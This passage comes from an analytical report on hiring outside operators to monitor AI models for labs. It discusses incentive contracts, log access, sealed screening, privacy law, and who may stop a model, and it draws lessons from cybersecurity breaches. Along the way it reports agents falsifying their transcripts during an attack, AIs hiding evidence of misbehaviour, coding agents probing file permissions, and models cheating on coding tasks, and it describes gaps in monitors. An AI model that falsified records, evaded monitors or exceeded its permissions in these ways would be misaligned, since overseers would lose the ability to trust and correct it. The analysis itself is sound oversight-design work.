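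Lee and colleagues' solution is for a provider that fails one client to pay its other clients. Under this scheme, an operator that served three labs and missed an incident at one would pay $50 million to each of the other two and nothing to the lab where the incident happened. Lee and colleagues prove that the same payments work whichever side has more bargaining power.

Under this arrangement, each AI lab would profit from its rivals' disasters and might withhold information that could help the operator prevent one. The arrangement also works only if the operator can pay in full and its misses become known. None of the contracts that Hui and colleagues surveyed used it.

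Hui and colleagues suggest a simpler contract, in which the provider compensates the client in full, but only if the client met a minimum standard of its own. A lab might have to show that it sent every log, gave two weeks' notice of each new model and answered questions within an hour. Somebody could check these things from records after an incident, and the lab would have a reason to do them. If the provider's payments are capped, this contract also fails to produce full effort, but in their model it still does better than paying third parties.

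The assumption that the client suffers the loss fits AI labs worst. In the penalty example, careful monitoring catches 0.08 more incidents a year. If catching an incident prevents all its harm, careful monitoring is worth paying $10 million for, from society's point of view, whenever an incident would cost more than $125 million. A lab that bears a quarter of the harm would want to pay for it only if an incident would cost more than $500 million. Between those figures, the lab and its operator could both be content with careless monitoring, and even a contract that aligned their interests perfectly would not help anyone else.

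### Should one firm both prevent and detect?

An operator that can block actions has two jobs, preventing harm and detecting harm that got through. Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2014), in *Outsourcing Information Security*, asked whether a company should give both jobs to the same security provider. They assume that neither the company nor the provider can be sure of seeing a breach when it happens, and that finding breaches often takes specialised effort.

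Cezar and colleagues found that a provider responsible for both preventing and detecting breaches has much less reason to detect them, because each one it finds is evidence that its own prevention failed. Hiring a second firm for detection reduces this problem but can leave the client worse off overall, because the interests of the client and the two firms diverge, and the client no longer benefits from having the people who know the defences look for holes in them. Cezar and colleagues propose a third contract that improves on both in several respects.

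One argument against leaving monitoring to the lab is that the lab trains the model and builds its safeguards. If its monitor finds a serious failure, the mistake is the lab's own, and it may want to hide it. An outside operator that had no part in the safeguards would not have that motive. But under full handover the operator would also decide what to block, so every incident it found afterwards would be one it had let through. Giving the operator more power could therefore make it less willing to find harm.

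The second finding points to a drawback of separating prevention from monitoring, because an operator that does no prevention work would know less about where an AI model is likely to go wrong. Cezar and colleagues' model also assumes that the client wants to know about breaches. A lab that would rather not know might give both jobs to one firm for that reason.

### Selling the cure

Operators could also make money by fixing what they find. Hui and colleagues point out that a security provider may exaggerate a client's risk to sell unnecessary protection, and that the client may be unable to judge the advice. The same difficulty arises with doctors and mechanics.

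Suppose an operator reports that a lab's coding agents keep looking for ways around file permissions, and offers a tool that blocks these attempts, as Apollo's Watcher might. The operator gains from making the problem look serious until the lab buys the tool, and from making it look solved afterwards, because further incidents would show that the tool doesn't work. It could therefore raise too many alarms before the sale and too few after it, even if the agents' behaviour doesn't change.

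The simplest rule would bar an operator from selling safeguards to any lab it monitors, during the contract and for a year or two afterwards. The operator could still describe a fault in enough detail for the lab or another vendor to fix it. The rule would make the work less profitable, so the monitoring fee would have to be higher. The rule might also deter firms whose experience of building safeguards makes them good at finding faults.

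### A few very large clients

Fox-IT monitors hundreds of networks, so losing one would hardly affect its finances. An AI operator might have only three clients. If each paid $30 million a year and the operator's costs were $80 million, it would make $10 million a year in profit. Losing one lab would turn that into a $20 million annual loss until the operator could cut staff. Even if a lab couldn't end the contract early, the operator would still be thinking about whether the lab would renew it.

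An operator paid per session monitored would earn more as the model became more popular and would lose money by pausing it. On a contract worth $30 million a year, a week's pause would cost the operator nearly $600,000. A fee that continued during a pause would remove this conflict, and a lab could agree to one without a new law.

A law that required smaller developers to have outside monitoring would give operators more clients. Hui, Hui and Yue (2012), in *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement*, predict from a model that a mandatory security standard makes a provider work harder and take on more clients. But a frontier lab would probably still pay far more than a small developer, so an operator with many clients could still get most of its income from a few of them.

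### Bonuses, insurance, levies and non-profits

**Bonuses for finds** avoid one weakness of penalties, because the operator has every reason to report its successes. In the example, care leads to 0.08 more finds a year, so a bonus of $125 million per serious incident found would make care worth its cost. A careful operator would earn an average of $22.5 million a year in bonuses, so its fixed fee could be lower. But it would find nothing in about 37% of five-year contracts, so a small firm could go bankrupt despite doing excellent work.

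Smaller bonuses for lesser problems would give the operator a steadier income. If it found 80 more of these problems a year by being careful, a bonus of $125,000 for each would cover the cost of that care. But the operator would then search for whatever earned bonuses, which might be minor faults that are easy to find. It would also argue for a broad definition of a fault, and it would lose income if the lab fixed its models properly.

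A reward could instead go to an employee who reveals that the operator is monitoring less carefully than it should. Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2021), in *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers*, examine rewards, funded by fines and recovered assets, for people who expose banks' failures to stop money laundering. If a reward raised the chance of a miss becoming known from 50% to 90%, the penalty needed would fall from $250 million to about $139 million, which is still more than a small operator could pay.

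Insurance could solve the problem of payment. An insurer that covered the $250 million penalty at cost would charge a careful operator $2.5 million a year and a careless one $12.5 million. The $10 million difference would give even a small firm a reason to be careful, but only if the insurer could tell careful operators from careless ones. If it charged both the same, an operator would save money by being careless and the insurer would pay for the misses. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* describes the standard solution, which is to observe how much care customers take and set their premiums accordingly. To do this for monitoring operators, an insurer would need to find inspectors among the few people who understand monitoring.

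Insurance also does little to reduce harm to others. *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks* (Zhao, Xue and Whinston, 2013) concludes that insurance doesn't correct poor investment in security when one firm's risk depends on another's. The attack on Hugging Face was an extreme case of such dependence.

A levy on all labs would free the operator from having to please any one of them, but the body that distributed the money would become its most important client. If the levy gave the operator a fixed payment, the operator would also still have an incentive to skimp on work that others can't see, because it keeps what it doesn't spend. The levy would work better if part of it paid for inspections of the operator's work and the operator's renewal depended on the results.

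A **non-profit operator** would have no owners to pocket those savings, but its managers would still want to avoid blame and be tempted to spend monitoring money on more interesting research. It would also probably have less money to lose, so penalties would influence it less. Its main advantage would be staff who care about catching dangerous behaviour even when nobody checks their work, and who might accept lower pay to do it. Their commitment could matter more than any contract clause, but it is easier to sustain in a team of 35 researchers than among hundreds of analysts reading harmless sessions through the night.

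## What an outside monitor must see, and the risk of showing it

Even an operator with dedicated staff and sound incentives can catch only what the lab lets it see. The fifth premise is that outsiders can see the logs they need at acceptable risk. Which logs they need depends on the problem they are looking for, and detecting the hardest problems requires the most revealing logs.

### Messages, histories and reasoning

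Obvious misuse often shows in a single message. If someone asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a classifier can usually flag the request from the text alone, so the operator could do this job without names or past conversations. But most of the messages it flagged would be innocent, so its analysts would still read things people had told a chatbot in confidence, such as medical symptoms.

A careful misuser asks only questions that look innocent one at a time. Suppose one account in a million belongs to someone planning an attack, and a certain kind of technical question is twice as likely to come from that person as from anyone else. One such question raises the chance that the account is dangerous to two in a million, which is not worth anyone's time. Ten of them from one account multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about one in a thousand. If the person asks two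 questions from each of five accounts, the chance for each account is only four in a million. (The calculation treats each question as separate evidence, which is generous, because an innocent researcher also asks related questions in a row.)

The monitor needs payment details, internet addresses and login times to connect the five accounts. These records also identify every innocent customer. A business customer's account history may include source code, contracts and details of unreleased products.

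To detect misbehaviour by the model, a monitor needs to see whole sessions, including tool calls and chain of thought. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only its actions. Labs usually hide the raw reasoning from customers, partly because competitors could train their own models on it, but they have shown it to outsiders on a small scale. For its report on early 2026, METR received raw chains of thought from the most capable internal models of all four participating companies.

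Even complete transcripts may not be enough, since agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of theirs. A monitor could catch this by comparing transcripts with separate records of network traffic and file changes. Charnock and colleagues note that investigators from METR and Redwood Research could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data at OpenAI. An operator that wanted to run activation probes would also need to connect its software to the computers that run the model.

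| Task | What the monitor needs | What this exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misuse | Single messages and answers | Users' confidences |
| Misuse spread over many sessions | Account histories, and details that link accounts | Users' identities and habits; business customers' trade secrets |
| Misbehaviour in public use | Whole sessions, with tool calls and reasoning | Customers' files and code; the model's raw reasoning |
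| Misbehaviour inside the lab | All of the above for staff, plus permissions and network records | The lab's research methods and security |

The last row is the most sensitive for the lab. Every day, an operator monitoring Anthropic's internal agents would see the kind of material that Anthropic redacted from METR's report on the company's research speed.

### Showing the monitor less

A lab could reduce these risks by sending the operator a random sample of the logs, logs with sensitive details removed, or summaries.

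Samples work well for common faults and badly for rare ones. In the earlier example of 100 million daily sessions, a 1% sample contains a million sessions. A fault that affects one session in a thousand would appear about 1,000 times, enough to measure it. But if only 100 sessions a day are harmful, the sample will contain one on average, and none on about 37% of days. A sample also breaks up account histories unless the lab samples whole accounts.

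Redaction keeps every session but removes names, addresses, passwords and other details. This does little harm to a search for dangerous chemistry questions, but it may remove the detail that would reveal an agent's misbehavior. If software blanks out every file name, an analyst can see that the engineer's agent opened a file it had first failed to open, but not that the file held passwords. The lab would also choose the redaction rules, so it could hide a project from the operator by calling its name confidential. Replacing each name with a consistent code would be better, because the analyst could still follow one file or user through many sessions.

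Summaries go furthest. Anthropic's best-known system for producing them is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described in *Clio*. It works in four steps:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and extracts a few attributes, such as its topic, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar attributes.
3. A model gives each group a title and a short description, again without private details. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
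4. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

Anthropic's researchers used Clio to study a million conversations and learn what people did with Claude. It also helped them find misuse, including a set of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam meant to fool search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio also turned up false alarms, such as those over violence in Dungeons & Dragons games.

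An outside operator could learn a lot about broad trends from such summaries and could spot large, coordinated abuse. But it would miss most of the worst cases, because the rule that protects individual users' privacy also hides individual criminals. If Clio drops any group with fewer than 50 accounts (an invented threshold), ten people who are each trying to build a weapon will either be left out of the summaries or be counted in a larger group about chemistry.

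Two later systems handle this trade-off differently. In *Urania* (2025), Liu, Cohen and colleagues built a system like Clio with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the results would be nearly the same if any one person's data were left out. This protects users better than telling a model to omit private details, since models make mistakes. But a system whose results barely change when one user is removed can't be used to find that user. In February 2025 Anthropic described a system for monitoring models that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can notice a scheme, such as a click farm, that isn't apparent from any single step. Reviewers can trace these summaries back to the sessions that raised concern, which makes them more useful for monitoring but less private.

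Another weakness of all the summaries is that, if the lab's model writes them, an outside operator has to trust that model to mention what matters.

### Where the monitor could run

An operator could also see full logs without taking them away, by working at the lab's offices or running its software in a sealed computing environment. If the lab were willing to send it the data, the operator could use its own computers instead.

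Outsiders have begun working on the lab's premises. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's team company hardware, a place to work, and access to internal tools. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work allows stronger physical controls than remote access, but warn that people in the building will also come across secrets unrelated to their task. They suggest supervising the outsiders, separating them from unrelated work, and limiting what they can take away.

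Those controls would suit a small team of assessors better than an operator. The worked example needed 23 to 45 analysts a day, and a lab that supervised them all could also see which sessions they opened. An employee worried about an investigation could learn of it before the analysts finished. Separating analysts from the rest of the company would also keep them from asking nearby colleagues questions, which is one of the main reasons to place them at the lab.

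The agents being watched could also be able to reach the monitor. According to the summary in METR's *Updates*, its post of 6 October 2026 argued that tools for observing AI systems should count as security-critical because AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If the lab sent a copy of each log off-site as soon as its systems wrote it, most agents could not reach the copy, but an agent that falsified the record before then would still fool both the lab's monitor and the outside one.

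**A sealed computing environment** uses processors that keep a program's memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor also issues a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program it is running. The operator would write a screening program, and the lab would inspect it to make sure it sends out only alerts. Both would then check the attestation to confirm that the inspected program is the one running, and the lab would feed in its logs. The operator would never receive the sessions that its program cleared.

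An outside operator would protect most users from data theft by keeping only the sessions that reach its analysts. In the worked example, about 1,080 of 100 million daily sessions reached a human analyst. If the operator kept only those for a month, a thief could steal about 32,000 sessions instead of three billion, though they would be the most sensitive ones.

The seal doesn't guarantee that the lab feeds in every log. An attestation shows only which program ran, so a lab that left out a secret project's logs would still get a valid one. Analysts also couldn't browse cleared sessions for problems that nobody had written a rule for. And because the lab would have inspected the program, it would know what the program misses. The operator could keep its detection rules secret and let the lab inspect only the part that controls what information leaves, but the lab would then have to trust that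 alerts didn't carry hidden data.

Copying the logs to **the operator's own systems** gives the operator the most freedom. It can search old logs again when it learns of a new problem, try different models, and investigate without the lab watching. It still can't see what the lab doesn't send, and the logs can be stolen from the operator as well as from the lab.

The safest combination would probably be to run the first screens over all logs in a sealed environment, then let a few vetted analysts read full flagged sessions on equipment the lab can't watch. This could give the operator nearly everything it needs to monitor public misuse. It would work less well for internal use, because the analysts would often need surrounding material that no screen had flagged. A lab could reasonably insist that analysts read that material on its premises.

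### What suppliers have lost

The most systematic treatment of these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI. It draws on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts, and Google supported the work. The paper sorts the dangers of giving evaluators access into seven categories: model theft, reconstructing a model's capabilities, manipulating the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists. It rates how severe each would be for six kinds of access, and assigns safeguards to the lab, the evaluator or both.

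Most of the seven categories concern harm to the model. An operator that reads logs but never handles the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would pose little risk of theft or manipulation. The main risks would be accidental exposure, stolen credentials and persistent access. Users' privacy would matter much more than it does with an evaluator who writes the test questions, but the framework has no separate category for it.

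Hurel and colleagues recommend established security principles, including giving people only the data they need and ending their access when the work is done. An operator can limit the data people see through redaction and sealed screening, but it can't easily end access because monitoring is continuous. The nearest substitute would be to let each analyst open one flagged session for a few hours and to renew the monitoring software's credentials every day.

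Security incidents can happen even at an organisation that takes security seriously. In February 2026, METR described its protections, which include approved devices, restrictions on which programs can run, and rules that let researchers view transcripts only from models they are authorised to access (METR, 2026). It later disclosed two security incidents from the following months (METR, 2026).

In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in an AI-written app silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key it used to reach a lab's public models, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits from the lab. METR didn't notice at first because heavy use and odd errors were normal in its work and nobody was paying a bill. METR believes the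 attacker took nothing except the key.

In May, METR accidentally exposed a tool for querying a database. Someone who found a bug in the tool could have read unpublished evaluation data and some sensitive model output that METR had put in the database by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers had also probed the tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and increased its monitoring.

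METR made these findings itself, with help from its security consultants. They are fairly reassuring about the barriers around METR's most sensitive data, but less reassuring about the threats a larger operator would face. The attackers in May may have wanted access to frontier models. An operator holding millions of private conversations would also attract other criminals and probably spies.

In November 2025 an attacker also copied data from one of OpenAI's ordinary suppliers, Mixpanel, which measured how people used OpenAI's website for developers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data concerned some users of its developer platform and a limited number of ChatGPT users. It may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites, and account identifiers. The attacker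 got no conversations, passwords, keys or payment details. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November.

Mixpanel was not monitoring AI models, so we can't infer from this case how often an operator would lose data. The case does show why the amount of data a supplier holds matters. Mixpanel never received conversations, so it could not lose them, but an operator needs at least some of them. OpenAI also responded by dropping Mixpanel, which is easy to do with an analytics tool. If a lab dropped its only monitor after a breach, its models would immediately be unmonitored.

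### Privacy law, promises and court orders

Even a perfectly secure operator might not be allowed to read everything. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. For a consumer chatbot, the lab is normally the controller. It could hire an operator as a processor under a contract that covers confidentiality, security and what happens to the data when the work ends.

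A processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions. If the lab instructs the operator to look for cyberattacks, and the operator decides to look for something the lab would rather ignore, the operator may be breaking its contract and the law. An operator that decides for itself what to search for would probably count as a controller and need its own legal grounds for using people's data. A law requiring outside monitoring could provide those grounds. Without such a law, the easiest legal arrangement for a lab is to hire the operator as a processor, which leaves the operator least independent.

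Business customers can also have a say in whether an outside operator sees their data. When a hospital uses a lab's model on patient records, the hospital is usually the controller and the lab its processor. The operator would then be a subprocessor, which the lab can't add without the hospital's authorisation. Even if the hospital has given general permission in advance, the lab must tell it about the change and give it a chance to object. If the most cautious customers refused, the operator would be unable to monitor models used by banks, hospitals and law firms, where a misbehaving agent could do serious damage.

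Some customers also have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the lab does not keep their prompts and answers after processing them. A second monitor that works from copied logs would have nothing to read. The operator's software could still screen the traffic as it passed through the lab's computers and record only its verdict. But an analyst investigating an alert could not read the session that triggered it, and would have no history to search for a harmful project carried out slowly over many sessions. A lab could ask these customers to let it keep flagged sessions, though that would weaken the privacy protection they had paid for.

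Courts can override a lab's plans for deleting data. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer ChatGPT and much of the developer traffic, but OpenAI said the order did not affect its enterprise and education customers or developers with zero-data-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended in September 2025, but the court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

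If an outside operator kept its own copies of the logs, litigants could seek them from the operator as well as the lab. A court could order the operator to stop deleting logs even if its contract required deletion after 30 days. The 2025 order didn't affect zero-retention customers because there were no stored logs of their conversations to preserve, so a monitor that never keeps cleared sessions offers better protection than one that promises to delete them later.

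### The cost of reading

Reading logs at scale is also expensive. Investigations use capable models to examine records closely, but routine monitoring would read most sessions once, with a cheaper model.

The savings depend mainly on the first screen. Suppose each of the 100 million daily sessions contains 5,000 tokens, for a total of 500 billion tokens a day. Reading them all with a capable model at $5 per million tokens would cost $2.5 million a day, or more than $900 million a year. A small model at 10 cents per million would cost $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. Using the capable model to read only the 100,000 sessions flagged by the small one would add $2,500 a day. These prices and lengths are invented, and coding agents that work for hours would produce much longer sessions.

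The first screen accounts for about 95% of the cost, so an operator could save money by letting the lab run it and reading only what it flagged. This would also keep most conversations inside the lab and avoid several of the legal problems, but the operator would miss everything that the lab's screen was not designed to find. For another $2,500 a day, the operator could have the capable model reread a random one in a thousand of the cleared sessions. That would show whether the screen regularly missed a common fault. But in the worked example, the screen misses ten harmful sessions a day, and the operator would find one of them about every hundred days.

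## Who may act on an alert

Finding a harmful session does little good unless somebody stops it. The sixth premise is that an operator's findings lead to timely action. This depends largely on who has response authority, the power to act on an alert.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

An operator could hold any of four levels of power:

| Power | What the operator can do | What the lab must provide | Harm it can prevent |
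|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tell the lab, which may ignore it | Someone to contact | Harm that builds over days, if the lab listens |
| Recommend | Propose a step, which the lab must take or refuse in writing by a deadline | A manager on call with authority to decide | Harm that builds over hours or days |
| Take limited steps | Hold a command, end a session or suspend an account, under rules agreed beforehand | Controls inside its serving system | Harm that happens in seconds or minutes |
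| Stop the model | Withdraw the model from everyone, even if the lab objects | A shutdown control that it can't override | Harm that the lab refuses to stop |

The serving system consists of the computers and programs that run the model and pass its answers and commands to users and tools. If the engineer's coding agent is about to copy the forbidden file to a public website, only a check inside the serving system could hold the command in time. A phone call would come too late, and so would the human review that OpenAI's March system provided within 30 minutes. An operator could write the check's rules or even supply its software, but the lab would have to install the check and could later remove it.

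Many harms develop more slowly. If a customer is planning an attack over several weeks, suspending the account tomorrow may work nearly as well as suspending it today. The agents that attacked Hugging Face set up their main message board three days before the attack began. A phone call to OpenAI during those three days would have been early enough, if OpenAI had acted on it.

Stopping a model against the lab's wishes is hardest to arrange, because the lab has the model's weights and the computers and can start it again. In its research work, OpenAI can already halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so the technical means exist. A contract could require a lab to obey such an order from an operator, but if the lab refused, the operator would have to go to court while the model kept running.

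Security firms and their clients have divided these powers in different ways, and inquiries have examined what happened in several serious failures.

### Target: alerts without action

The Senate Commerce Committee staff's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) relies on press reports and outside experts to reconstruct the theft, because Target had not finished its own investigation.

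Attackers got into Target's network on 12 November 2013, apparently with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had infected most of its cash registers with software that copied customers' card details. That day they also installed software to send the details out of the network, and Target's FireEye detection system raised an urgent alert. It raised more alerts around 2 December, when the attackers updated their software and began sending the data out. Target's antivirus software had already flagged the server identified in the FireEye alerts around 28 November.

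Target's security team received FireEye's alerts and had the power to act on them, but it did not respond. It also had not allowed FireEye's software to delete the malware automatically. Target learned of the theft on 12 December, when the US Department of Justice contacted it, and removed most of the malware on 15 December, 15 days after FireEye's first alert. The attackers took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes reporting that the alerts came early enough to prevent the theft of any card data.

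The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff thought that Target might have dismissed it as a false alarm if the system raised many of them. Automatic deletion would have been much faster than any analyst, but it would also have deleted harmless files that the system flagged. 30 November was the Saturday after Thanksgiving, when a fault in the cash registers would do a shop the most harm. This may have made Target reluctant to let software act alone.

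Giving an outside analyst only the power to cut one suspicious server off from the internet would have cost Target less. The analyst would have had about two days to do it before the data began to leave.

### Ireland: one attacker, four responses

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services and has about 70,000 computers and other devices. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an inquiry commissioned by the HSE's board, describes how a ransomware attack spread through the HSE's network. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them.

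On 18 March 2021 an HSE employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. On 31 March the antivirus software on that computer detected two tools that ransomware gangs often use, but it was in monitor mode, so it did not block them. The attacker reached the HSE's servers on 7 May and seven hospitals over the next few days. Several organisations then had warnings before the ransomware ran:

| Organisation | Warning | Response | Result on 14 May |
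|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Its security supplier emailed on 12 May about two servers, and on 13 May about at least 16 systems | Scanned the two servers; asked another team to restart servers | Ransomware ran |
| Hospital A | It saw alerts itself by 12 May | Hired investigators, reset 4,500 passwords, changed its firewall and contacted the HSE | Prevented the attack |
| Hospital C | Its antivirus software raised alerts on 10 May, and its supplier called the risk low | Did not investigate | Ransomware ran |
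| Department of Health | Its security supplier alerted it on 13 May | Called the national cybersecurity centre and hired a response firm, which installed detection software on most systems | Blocked the ransomware on nearly all systems |

The HSE switched off all its computer systems to contain the attack. The Stack reports that the ransomware affected more than 80% of them, and that 31 of Ireland's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), the HSE took 57 days to detect the attack and 130 days to restore its services.

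The HSE and the Department of Health each received a warning from its own supplier the day before the ransomware ran. Both suppliers left the response to the client, with opposite results. The comparison isn't perfect, because the HSE's network was far larger and the attacker had been inside it for eight weeks. But it suggests that notification works when the client has people who understand the warning and can call for help quickly.

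A duty to answer might not have saved the HSE. It answered its supplier's first email the same day, confirming that it had run the scans the supplier had asked for. It also investigated Hospital A's warning, but wrongly concluded that the suspicious activity came from the hospital, when it came from the HSE itself. A duty to answer helps only if somebody judges whether the answer is adequate and the operator can object if it isn't.

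The suppliers also made mistakes that extra powers would not have fixed. The HSE's supplier wrote on 13 May about threats that its software had been failing to handle since 7 May. Hospital C's supplier said that the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, but PwC found that the software had failed to quarantine the malicious files. Because that supplier thought the danger had passed, it would have had no reason to shut anything down, even with the power to do so.

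### SingHealth: an operator that kept quiet

SingHealth, a public healthcare group in Singapore, owned its patient database, but a separate organisation, IHiS, ran it. IHiS was also responsible for the database's cybersecurity and for responding to and reporting incidents. This was close to a full handover of monitoring, although IHiS also ran the system it monitored. The blog post *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (barnoldlaw, 2019) reprints the official inquiry's summary of what went wrong.

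IHiS's administrators noticed unauthorised logins and failed attempts to reach the database on 11 June 2018, and saw similar activity on three more days that month. On 27 June the attacker began copying patients' records. On 4 July an administrator noticed suspicious database queries and stopped them with colleagues' help, and the attacker got no more records after that. IHiS's senior managers learned of the attack only on 9 July, and SingHealth's senior managers on 10 July, 29 days after the first signs. The attacker had taken personal details of almost 1.5 million patients and had searched specifically for the prime minister's.

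The incident response manager delayed his report because he thought it would put more pressure on him and his team. The inquiry also found signs that staff feared a false alarm would make them look bad. The security officer who should have checked the manager's judgement left the decision to him. Both misunderstood what counted as a security incident.

SingHealth was in no position to notice any of this. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, in *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), describes SingHealth as ultimately responsible for the database but "wholly dependent on IHiS", even at the management level. The data protection regulator fined IHiS S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000, its largest fines up to then but together only about 67 Singapore cents per patient.

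The inquiry commended the vigilance of several of the administrators who cut off the queries. But the reporting failed because IHiS's middle managers could decide whether anyone above them heard about the attack. An AI operator could have the same problem if its shift leaders decided which alerts reached the lab.

The inquiry recommended that IHiS's response plan state clearly that an attempt to break in is a reportable incident, and give a wide range of examples. An AI operator's contract could likewise require a report whenever an agent tries to get around a permission, whether or not it succeeds. A manager worried about looking foolish would then no longer decide whether to report, but the rule would also produce many reports about harmless tests.

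### CrowdStrike: a monitor that did the damage

Giving a monitor more power also increases the harm it can do by accident. CrowdStrike's software runs on clients' machines, where it watches for attacks and can block them. The company caused a worldwide computer failure the month after MITRE published the results of its 2024 test, in which CrowdStrike had done best of the four providers whose results CyberCompare reported.

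CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to the company's software. New versions of the program go through extensive testing and a staged release, and clients can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates to the patterns the program looks for go out much faster so that it can recognise new attacks, and clients could not delay these.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty pattern update. A bug in its checking program let the file through, and Windows machines that loaded it crashed. The Hacker News (2024) reports that CrowdStrike later blamed several shortcomings, chiefly that parts of its system expected different numbers of inputs. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimates that it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical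 Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

CrowdStrike monitored its clients' machines for attacks and could change what ran on them, and the clients could not delay those changes. An independent operator would be in a similar position if it could update a check inside an AI lab's serving system at any time. A badly written rule might match ordinary requests and block every customer within minutes.

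CrowdStrike promised to release pattern updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and to let clients choose when and where to install them. An AI operator could likewise try each new rule on 1% of sessions, and at first only record what the rule would have blocked. This would leave the other 99% without the new protection for a while, which is a drawback if an attack is already under way.

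The lab and the operator would also have to agree in advance whether the model should keep running if the check breaks, or stop until somebody repairs it. Keeping it running probably makes sense for most customers' conversations, since few are dangerous and many people depend on the service. Stopping may be safer for agents that can change a lab's own code.

### How sure should someone be before stopping a model?

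Target and the HSE did too little about the warnings they received, while CrowdStrike had the power to change too much too quickly. Whether to stop a model depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm would come from stopping the model needlessly or from leaving a dangerous one running.

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *D* the cost of stopping a model that was doing nothing wrong, and *H* the harm that a stop would prevent if the alert is real. Stopping is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*D*. The expected cost of letting the model continue is *pH*. Stopping is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to:

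*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If a wrongful stop costs $10 million and a real incident would do $100 million of harm, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. (This counts *H* after subtracting whatever a justified stop costs. If *H* didn't allow for that, the threshold would be *D*/*H*, or 10%, which is nearly the same.)

People who bear only some of these costs will use a different threshold:

| Who decides | Wrongful stop costs them | Missed harm costs them | They stop the model above |
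|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears every cost | $10 million | $100 million | 9% |
| A lab that bears a tenth of the harm | $10 million | $10 million | 50% |
| An operator blamed for harm but not for wrongful stops | $0 | $100 million | 0% |
| An operator charged 1% of each | $100,000 | $1 million | 9% |

Suppose an alert has a 30% chance of being real, and the expected cost is $30 million if the model keeps running and $7 million if it is stopped. The lab should stop the model. But if the lab would bear only $3 million of the $30 million and all of the $7 million, it has a financial reason to wait.

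An operator that pays nothing for wrongful stops makes the opposite mistake. It would stop the model over an alert with a 1% chance of being real, preventing $1 million of expected harm at an expected cost of $9.9 million to others, including the lab's customers. If a hospital relies on the model, a needless stop could harm patients as well as reduce the lab's revenue.

The same reasoning applies to individuals. The manager at IHiS expected immediate trouble for himself if he raised the alarm, while patients would bear most of the harm if he kept quiet. His threshold for raising it was therefore much too high, even though he worked for the operator. Giving the firm the right incentives doesn't help much if its analysts still get into trouble for false alarms.

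OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It suspended access to the model, then used what it had learned to build new tests and add monitoring. This is good evidence that a lab can stop its own model without an outsider forcing it to. But the suspension probably caused little disruption, since few people were using the model, and a lab might hesitate much longer over a product with millions of paying customers.

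### Dividing the authority

If a reluctant lab and a nervous operator shared the power to stop a model, they would not balance each other at a threshold near 9%, because only one party's threshold would matter. If either could stop the model alone, the operator would do so at the slightest suspicion. A rule requiring both to agree would keep the model running until the lab was 50% sure.

Changing who pays would work better. An operator that pays the same share of the costs of wrongful stops and missed incidents has the correct threshold, however small that share is. In the table, an operator that pays $100,000 for a wrongful stop and $1 million for a missed incident would stop the model when the probability of an incident reached 9%, and even a fairly small firm could afford those payments. They would be too small to make it monitor carefully, which took a $250 million penalty in the earlier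 example. But they would remove its financial reason to stop the model too readily or too late once it had seen the evidence.

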